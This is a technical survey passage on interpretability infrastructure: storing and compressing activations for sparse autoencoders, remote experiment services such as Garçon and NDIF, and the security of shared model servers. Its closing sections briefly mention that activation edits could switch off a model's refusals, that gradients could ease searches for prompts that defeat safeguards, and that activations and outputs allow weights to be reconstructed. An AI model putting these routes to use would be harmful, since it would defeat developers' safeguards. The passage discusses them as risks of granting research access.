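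Some methods need activations from many layers at once. A cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE, predicts the MLP outputs of several layers from shared features. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), which presents a library for training these networks, reports about 20 TB of activations for 300 million tokens on the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B. With a width of 2,048 and two bytes per number, the MLP inputs and outputs together take up 39 TB, so the reported figure may count only one of the two.

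If the researcher knows what to measure, the GPU can calculate it and discard the vectors. A norm or a probe score is one number per token, so at four bytes each, scores for 3 billion tokens take 12 GB instead of 43 TB. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) tested this with a probe inside SGLang on four GPUs, where users received each token only after the probe had scored it. Throughput fell by less than 8%. With 64 users, it fell by 4.8%, but the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Moving the probe to a fifth GPU reduced the loss to 0.6%, though throughput per GPU was lower because the extra GPU did only the scoring.

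A program can also keep just the tokens with the highest scores. This function updates the list for one direction after each batch:

```python
def update(best, best_ids, h, ids, direction, k=20):
    scores = torch.cat([best, h @ direction])
    all_ids = torch.cat([best_ids, ids])
    best, keep = scores.topk(min(k, len(scores)))
    return best, all_ids[keep]
```

Draye and colleagues do this for every feature of a trained transcoder, keeping the best examples on the GPU while reading a stream of, say, 10 million tokens. Their Llama transcoder has about a million features. Storing 20 examples per feature, at 16 bytes per example for the score and label, would take about 0.3 GB. Storing a 2,048-number vector at every layer for each of the 10 million tokens would take 655 GB.

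The disadvantage is that a researcher who later wants to test another direction has to run the model again.

### Using fewer bits per number

Yeung tested how much he could compress stored activations before an SAE trained on them learned different features. He trained SAEs on layer 6 activations from GPT-2 small for 20 million tokens, first using the original 32-bit values and then compressed copies, with the same starting weights and data order. A feature learned from the original values counted as recovered if the SAE trained on a compressed copy had a feature whose activations correlated with the original feature's above 0.9.

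| Stored values | Bytes per token | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, identical run | 3,072 | 100% |
| 16-bit (fp16) | 1,536 | 59.3% |
| 4-bit, each channel standardised | 388 | 38.0% |
| 32-bit, different random seed | 3,072 | 23.0% |
| 4-bit, one scale per token | 388 | 16.0% |
| 256 principal components | 512 | 7.8% |
| Random projection to 256 numbers | 512 | 2.8% |

SAE training is very sensitive to tiny changes, so the 59.3% is less alarming than it looks. Changing one value in a million by the smallest step that 32-bit numbers allow reduced recovery to 70.5%. Yeung therefore uses a different random seed as the baseline, and by that standard 16-bit storage and standardised 4-bit storage are acceptable.

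The simple 4-bit method fails because a few channels (entries of the vector) have much larger values than the rest. If the largest entry is 100 and the method has seven positive levels, the levels are about 14 apart, so every value between -7 and 7 rounds to zero. Standardising each channel first, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, puts the channels on a similar scale, so the smaller ones are no longer rounded away. The means and standard deviations take almost no space because they are stored once for all tokens.

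The usual test of an SAE, how well it reconstructs activations, would not have shown most of these differences. The SAEs left between 13.55% and 13.61% of the variance unexplained for all the acceptable formats, while recovery ranged from about 38% to 60%.

Yeung found the same pattern at two layers of Pythia-1.4B, but his training runs were short. The main runs trained each SAE on 33 million token readings, compared with 4 to 16 billion tokens for Gemma Scope. In those runs, a 4-bit format that also rotates the vectors recovered 1.63 times as many features as a new seed, but with ten times more training it recovered only 1.09 times as many. With equal disk space, 4-bit storage held activations from almost four times as much text as fp16 but did not measurably improve the features.

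CLT-Forge stores activations as 8-bit numbers with one scale per layer, then applies lossless compression. Draye and colleagues report a reconstruction error of 12.5% and a reduction in storage of up to 3.6 times. They also report a reduction from 20 TB to around 4 TB, but that is a factor of about five, and a 3.6-fold reduction would leave about 5.6 TB.

### Storing or streaming

The alternative to storing activations is to train the SAE while the model runs and discard them after use. *Llama Scope* did this to avoid the load on its disks. Lieberum and colleagues stored theirs. At 32-bit precision, 8 billion tokens from one place in one layer of Gemma 2 9B took up about 100 TiB (110 TB), and the whole project saved about 20 PiB. Its successor for the Gemma 3 models stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2*.

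Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing the activations for 10 to 100 days usually costs at most a tenth as much as rerunning the model once. They trained many SAEs on the same data with different settings, so they could reuse each file of activations. They recommend streaming if disk space is short, disks are slow or the researcher already knows the exact settings.

Stored activations also have to reach the SAE fast enough to keep up with training. Training one SAE on Gemma 2 9B required reading more than 1 GiB per second. The team put servers between the disks and the training jobs to read each batch once and share it among several jobs. In Yeung's tests with GPT-2 on an A100 GPU, using 4-bit instead of 32-bit files made training at most 1.09 times faster, because GPT-2's vectors are small enough that the disk could usually keep up.

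A third option is to store fewer activations and reuse them. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, trained 96 SAEs on layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, varying the number of different activations and the total amount of training. For an SAE with about 16,000 features and 1.28 billion training tokens, 20 million stored activations used 64 times each were nearly as good as fresh ones throughout. This reduced storage from 9.54 TiB to 153 GiB. An SAE with 128,000 features needed 160 million activations, or 1.19 TiB.

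The main risk of the smaller set is that it misses rare features. If tokens were independent, a feature that appears with probability p would be missing from a set of U tokens with probability (1 − p)^U. A feature that appears once in 10 million tokens would have about a 14% chance of being missing from 20 million tokens, and almost no chance of being missing from 160 million. Koriagin and colleagues chose their set sizes by explained variance, which rare features hardly affect. Automated interpretability scores came close to their best only with sets two to four times larger, although the differences were small. Each result comes from a single run, and halving the allowed quality loss doubled the required set size in several cases.

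Yeung's experiments support reuse on a smaller scale. SAEs trained with different seeds shared 33.3% of their features after about five passes over 20 million tokens, and 33.4% after the same amount of training in a single pass over fresh text.

Reuse also saves computation. If generating an activation costs C_gen and training on it costs C_SAE, and N is the total number of training tokens, streaming costs more by a factor of

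N(C_gen + C_SAE) / (U · C_gen + N · C_SAE)

If generation takes ten times as much compute as training and each activation is used 32 times, the factor is 8.4. If the two take equal compute, it is only 1.9. Koriagin and colleagues didn't measure running times, and their formula leaves out the time spent on disks.

Training libraries differ in whether they save activations to disk or compute them during training. saev, a library for image models, saves them to disk before training. CLT-Forge supports both methods and recommends storage for activations that the researcher will reuse. According to Draye and colleagues, EleutherAI's CLT-Training computes activations during training. SAELens, a widely used library, separates the training code from the source of activations, so a user can supply either a model or a set of files. Yeung notes that SAELens stores activations as 32-bit numbers by default,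 which take twice the space of fp16.

### Shuffling the activations

Tokens from the same text tend to have related activations. Without shuffling, a training batch of 4,096 vectors from 1,024-token texts would cover only four texts. Anthropic shuffles its activations to stop SAEs from learning patterns that depend on the order. Shuffling was easy when the data fitted on one GPU, but became a distributed computing problem when the data no longer fitted in memory.

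A program that streams can shuffle only what it has in memory. *Llama Scope* and *Breaking the Block* (2025) use a buffer that works like this:

```python
def shuffled(source, size, batch):
    buffer = source.read(size)
    while True:
        buffer = buffer[torch.randperm(size)]
        for i in range(0, size // 2, batch):
            yield buffer[i:i + batch]
        new = source.read(size // 2)
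        buffer = torch.cat([buffer[size // 2:], new])
```

Here, `source.read` runs the model until it has enough new activations, and half the buffer size must be a multiple of `batch`. Each round trains on a random half of the buffer and then replaces that half with new activations, so neighbouring tokens usually end up in different batches. A buffer of a million vectors from Llama 3.1 8B takes about 8 GB.

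Lieberum and colleagues shuffled their stored activations in groups of about a million, each covering nearly a thousand texts of 1,024 tokens. They suspected that a perfect shuffle would help little but didn't test this. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) kept the same method.

There is little evidence on how much shuffling matters. *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs* reports an informal test on one-layer models in which three SAEs trained without shuffling seemed better than comparable ones trained with it. Three runs on such small models are not enough to justify skipping shuffling elsewhere, particularly since shuffling in memory takes little compute. A team could test the effect on its own model by training several SAEs with the `randperm` line and several without it.

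## Running experiments on a shared remote model

Many experiments need a very large model but produce little data. The weights of Llama 3.1 70B take up 140 GB. In the Eiffel Tower task, the output of block 6 for ten tokens takes up about 160 KB at two bytes per number, and the predicted token is a single integer. One institution can therefore keep the model loaded, run code sent by researchers elsewhere, and return only the values they ask for.

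This doesn't help researchers who want to keep most of the activations. Saving the residual stream after each of the 80 layers for a million tokens would mean downloading 1.3 TB, which takes about six hours at 60 MB per second.

### Garçon, Anthropic's early design

Hooks in a notebook work well for small models, but Anthropic's researchers had no obvious way to use them on a model spread over several machines. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the tool they built to solve this. A researcher starts a Garçon server by giving it a name and the location of a saved model, then connects to it from a notebook. The software works out the number of GPUs.

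The researcher attaches a probe function to one of the model's probe points, Garçon's name for access points. This function receives the tensor and a "save context", an object for storing values, and it may return a new tensor, as a PyTorch hook can. If `p0` and `p6` are the names of the probe points after blocks 0 and 6, the Eiffel Tower task looks roughly like this:

```python
def read(ctx, tensor):
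    ctx.value = tensor

def zero(ctx, tensor):
    return 0 * tensor

rmodel = garcon.connect("my-garcon")
tokens = rmodel.encode("The Eiffel Tower is in the city of")
points = rmodel.probe_points

rmodel.forward(tokens, probes=[points[p6].probe(read)])
block6 = rmodel.recordings()[p6].value
logits = rmodel.forward(tokens, probes=[points[p0].probe(zero)])
```

The first run goes through these steps:

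1. The client uses a library called cloudpickle to turn the Python function into bytes, and sends it to the server with the tokens.
2. The server runs one process per GPU. One of these processes, rank 0, receives the request and passes it to all the others.
3. The processes run the forward pass in lockstep and call the function when the model reaches the probe point.
4. The values in the save context stay on the server.
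5. When the client calls `recordings()`, the server gathers the values at rank 0, which sends them back.

Elhage and colleagues concede that the interface is somewhat unwieldy, because the user has to fetch results separately and the server has to store them in the meantime. They kept results on the server so that a probe function could build them up over many runs. For example, as millions of texts pass through the model, a function can keep a running list of the ten tokens that most activate each neuron. Sending all the activations to the user instead would be orders of magnitude slower.

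Garçon took only about 1,000 lines of code, though it relied on Anthropic's existing software for distributed models. The team came to use it for nearly all its interpretability work, including on small models, because connecting to a running server was faster than loading a model again.

Later tools share many of Garçon's features, such as hook points in TransformerLens and running lists of top examples in CLT-Forge. NDIF also has one process that receives each request and shares it with the other GPUs. Unlike Garçon, NDIF serves people outside the organisation that runs it.

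### How NDIF handles a request

NDIF, the National Deep Inference Fabric, is a free service led by Northeastern University. It keeps open models loaded and runs nnsight experiments on them for many users. A user needs an API key and adds `remote=True` to the code. On Llama 3.1 70B, the Eiffel Tower task looks roughly like this:

```python
from nnsight import CONFIG, TransformersModel

CONFIG.set_default_api_key("YOUR_API_KEY")
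model = TransformersModel("meta-llama/Meta-Llama-3.1-70B")
prompt = "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of"

with model.session(remote=True):
    with model.trace(prompt):
        block6 = model.model.layers[6].output.detach().cpu().save()
        clean = model.output.logits[0, -1].argmax(-1).save()
    with model.trace(prompt):
        model.model.layers[0].output[:] = 0
        largest = model.output.logits.abs().max().save()
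```

The second run returns the size of the largest logit as a simple check. Llama has no bias terms, so once the residual stream is zero, every later layer adds zero to it. All the logits, and therefore `largest`, should be exactly zero.

The user's computer never loads the weights. NNsight's guide for AI agents lists the stages of a remote request, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe the server behind them:

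1. NDIF checks the API key and marks the request as received.
2. The request waits in the queue for its model.
3. NDIF dispatches the request to the model's head process, which shares it with the other GPUs.
4. The model runs. If the GPUs hold slices of a tensor, NDIF joins the slices before the user's code sees them and splits the result again afterwards.
5. The head process puts the saved values in a store, and the user's computer downloads them.

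The session in the example sends both runs as one request, so they wait in the queue only once. For long jobs, the user can set `blocking=False` and collect the result later.

The server sends only saved values back to the user's computer. If the code appends activations to a list created outside the `with` block, the user's copy of the list stays empty, so the code has to create and save the list inside the block. The model also runs with the server's library versions. If these differ from the user's, the same transformer block might return a tuple on one machine and a tensor on the other.

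### Is it faster than using your own GPUs?

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also compared NDIF with a cluster node that a researcher has to load the model onto first. They used the same four H100 GPUs and patching task as in their test of the libraries. The last column below, calculated from their times, shows how many separate runs it takes before the researcher's own node is faster overall.

| Model | Own node: load, then patch (seconds) | NDIF: set up, then patch (seconds) | Own node faster from |
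|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M | 0.64, 0.02 | 0.15, 0.54 | Run 1 |
| OPT 1.3B | 1.24, 0.07 | 0.41, 0.63 | Run 2 |
| OPT 6.7B | 3.47, 0.26 | 0.32, 0.55 | Run 11 |
| OPT 66B | 23.70, 1.89 | 0.42, 2.74 | Run 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.62, 1.99 | 0.70, 2.37 | Run 114 |

The paper's text reports that remote execution improves running time for models with 3 billion parameters or more, but its table contradicts this. Patching took longer on NDIF at every size, usually by 0.3 to 0.7 seconds, and NDIF was faster overall only because the model was already loaded. The break-even points, meaning the number of runs after which local execution takes less total time, are rough because remote times varied by a tenth of a second or more. Grouping runs into a session should also raise these numbers, because the runs share one trip to the server.

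Other users affect response time more. In a load test, up to 100 simulated users requested one layer's output from Llama 3.1 8B, and the median response time grew roughly linearly with the number of users. NDIF ran a separate forward pass for each request, one after another. The developers planned to combine requests into one batch, as inference engines do.

For most potential users, though, the comparison with four free H100s is beside the point, because they don't have any.

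### Why Petals is slow at patching

Petals is a peer-to-peer system in which each volunteer's computer runs a few layers of a large model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared it with NDIF by running private copies of both on a server with one A6000 GPU, accessed over a 60 MB per second network. The two systems were about equally fast at ordinary inference, but NDIF was much faster at activation patching.

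Petals can't run the user's code on its servers. To patch an activation, the user's computer has to download the residual stream at the chosen layer, change it and upload the result. In a model as wide as Llama 3.1 70B, 32 prompts of 20 tokens produce 10.5 MB per layer, which takes about 0.17 seconds in each direction on that network. For an experiment with 200 patches, like the John and Mary one in the first section, transfers would take about 70 seconds. NDIF can calculate the logit differences on the server and return 32 numbers per patch.

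On the other hand, volunteers who run Petals don't have to trust code written by strangers.

### The gap NDIF was meant to close

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues used the survey of 184 papers from the first section as part of their case for NDIF. They started with the 411 works cited in a review of interpretability research and removed surveys, tutorials, papers from before 2019 and papers that studied only closed or custom models. They then recorded the largest model in each remaining paper. In 2019–2020, the median publicly released model was 2.7 times as large as the median model studied. By 2024, it was 10.3 times as large.

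These figures describe the field in 2024. They depend on which papers one review cited, and the team had to estimate some of the benchmark scores from model size. In the original study, 60.6% of the papers since February 2023 used models that scored below 40% on the knowledge test MMLU. *NDIF*, a 2026 conference poster from Northeastern University, instead reports a 40% performance gap on MMLU between commonly studied models and frontier systems.

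If the team is right that engineering barriers keep researchers on small models, a free service should lead them to study larger ones. According to NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box*, researchers have published more than 110 papers with NDIF and nnsight. This is good evidence of demand, but not that researchers have moved to larger models, because nnsight also runs on a laptop and some of the papers may be about small models.

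### NDIF's models and hardware in 2026

NDIF's home page lists one node with eight H200 GPUs and six nodes with four A40s each, 32 GPUs in total. Of the four models it features, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B are "hot", while Llama 3.1 405B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 are "warm", which probably means that users have to wait while NDIF loads them. Limited GPU memory would explain the difference. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3.1 405B needs 810 GB of the H200 node's roughly 1,130 GB, so DeepSeek R1 can't be on that node at the same time.

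All four models date from January 2025 or earlier, and the largest is smaller than the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5, which vLLM-Lens can run. Users can deploy other models on demand, but a team with its own GPUs and a plugin for an inference engine may still have better access to the newest and largest open models.

It is less clear who may use the service. NDIF's *Get Started* describes all its models as open for public use, but *The Fabric* limits the publicly funded computers to educational and research users who have a US affiliation or a US collaborator. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds the project, and NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* includes NDIF among the users of the country's shared AI research resources.

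### eDIF, a European pilot

NDIF's software is open source, so other institutions can run their own copies. In *eDIF*, Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2025) describe a trial at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany from 12 May to 25 June 2025. They chose 16 researchers from 29 applicants and gave them free access to a server with eight 48 GB A6000 GPUs.

| Model | GPUs |
|---|---|
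| GPT-2 small | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 5 |

The largest model, which the abstract calls DeepSeek-R1-70B, is a version of Llama trained on the outputs of the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1. The three models used all eight GPUs because NDIF's software couldn't put two models on one GPU. GPT-2 small, whose weights take about half a gigabyte, took up a whole 48 GB GPU.

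Use grew to more than 700 requests on one day near the end. The server mostly kept working, but models sometimes froze, and those spread over several GPUs occasionally crashed when code used their weights. Participants also waited a long time to download activations. They rated ease of use at 4.2 out of 5, though the organisers had selected people who already wanted such a service.

Heithoff and colleagues also tried NDIF's software on a university cluster with AMD GPUs. The model code needed few changes because PyTorch hid most of the differences between AMD and NVIDIA hardware. The cluster's rules caused more trouble. NDIF's software uses Docker, which needs administrator rights that the cluster's users don't have, so the team had to switch to another container system. The cluster also gives each job a fixed time limit, whereas a shared model should stay loaded all the time. Universities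 that want to offer such a service will probably need dedicated machines.

### Whose code can a shared server trust?

A Garçon server runs any Python code it receives, so a probe function can read the server's files or overwrite the model's weights. This is acceptable only if everyone who can connect is trustworthy. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues conclude that sharing a Garçon server is unsafe, so each user needs a separate copy of the model. Elhage and colleagues mention that several users can share a server because it keeps a separate save context for each connection. Separate contexts keep users from mixing up their results, but they wouldn't prevent malicious code from reading another user's results.

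NDIF originally accepted experiments as intervention graphs, which named operations, such as a matrix product, and the server supplied the code for them. If none of the permitted operations could open a file, a graph couldn't read one. Users also worked with a copy of the weights, so they couldn't change the model for others. The graph limited which operations users could run, but not how much memory or time those operations took.

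This argument no longer holds, because nnsight now runs the user's Python code directly. nnsight's technical documentation has a section on remote execution called "Python Module Whitelist", which suggests that NDIF restricts the modules a request may use. Such a list gives weaker protection than a graph. It has to include PyTorch, which has its own functions for reading and writing files. Python code can also reach classes it never imported, since `object.__subclasses__()` lists classes that other code has loaded. The server's developers can block each of these routes, but they have to anticipate all of them.

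nnsight's worker threads do not isolate users from each other, because threads in one process share memory. A stronger design would run each request in a separate container with no network access, read-only weights and limits on memory and time. It is unclear how much of this NDIF does.

The stakes are lower than at a company, because anyone can already download the weights of these models. The main dangers are that one user's code could read another's unpublished experiment or alter the shared weights, which would change everyone's later results. Researchers can detect some changes to the weights by running a fixed prompt before and after an experiment and comparing the logits. They should also avoid sending confidential text.

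### What access to closed models would involve

NDIF can't host models such as GPT-4 and Claude, because their developers keep the weights secret. Outside researchers could still study them through structured access, in which the developer runs the model and decides what an interface exposes. *NDIF resilient ecosystem*, a paper from the NDIF project, credits the proposal for such research interfaces to a 2023 report by Bucknall and Trager. An interface could offer several kinds of access:

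| Access | Possible use | Main risk for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Scores calculated on the server | Testing a probe, measuring the effect of a patch | Slow leakage of information |
| Activations | Training probes and SAEs | Reconstruction of weights |
| Edits to activations | Steering, patching | Switching off refusals |
| Gradients | Attribution | Easier search for prompts that defeat safeguards |

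Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could adopt NDIF's approach and still protect their weights. With unrestricted access to activations, this would be wrong. The second matrix of an MLP turns its activations a into the output y:

y = aW + b

Each token gives one such equation. In GPT-2 small, a has 3,072 entries, so the activations and outputs for 3,073 tokens, just over three texts of the maximum length, are normally enough to solve for all 2.4 million entries of W and b. Rounding adds some error, which an attacker can reduce by using more tokens. Hiding the weights therefore does little to protect them if users can save both the input and the output of a linear layer.

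A developer could instead expose only the residual stream between blocks, or return only scores and limit their number. A few thousand patching results don't contain enough information to reconstruct 2.4 million weights. Such a limit is easier to enforce if requests use a fixed set of operations, like nnsight's original graph or the instructions in vLLM-Lens, because the server can determine in advance what each request will return. If requests could contain arbitrary Python code, the server would have to inspect the results.

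Limits on output don't prevent misuse, since a user who can steer the model may be able to make it answer dangerous requests without seeing any activations. A developer could vet users, restrict which edits they may make, or return measurements without the generated text, but each restriction would also rule out some legitimate experiments.

The main commercial services still don't give the public access to their models' internals. NDIF describes ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as black boxes whose users can send inputs and receive outputs but can't observe or change the computation between them. Selected researchers may have more access through private arrangements. The work on closed models described so far took place inside the companies, with Garçon at Anthropic and the Gemini probes at Google. Outsiders can study open models from the same developers, such as Google's Gemma and OpenAI's GPT-OSS,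 but they can't check whether a mechanism they find in Gemma also exists in Gemini.
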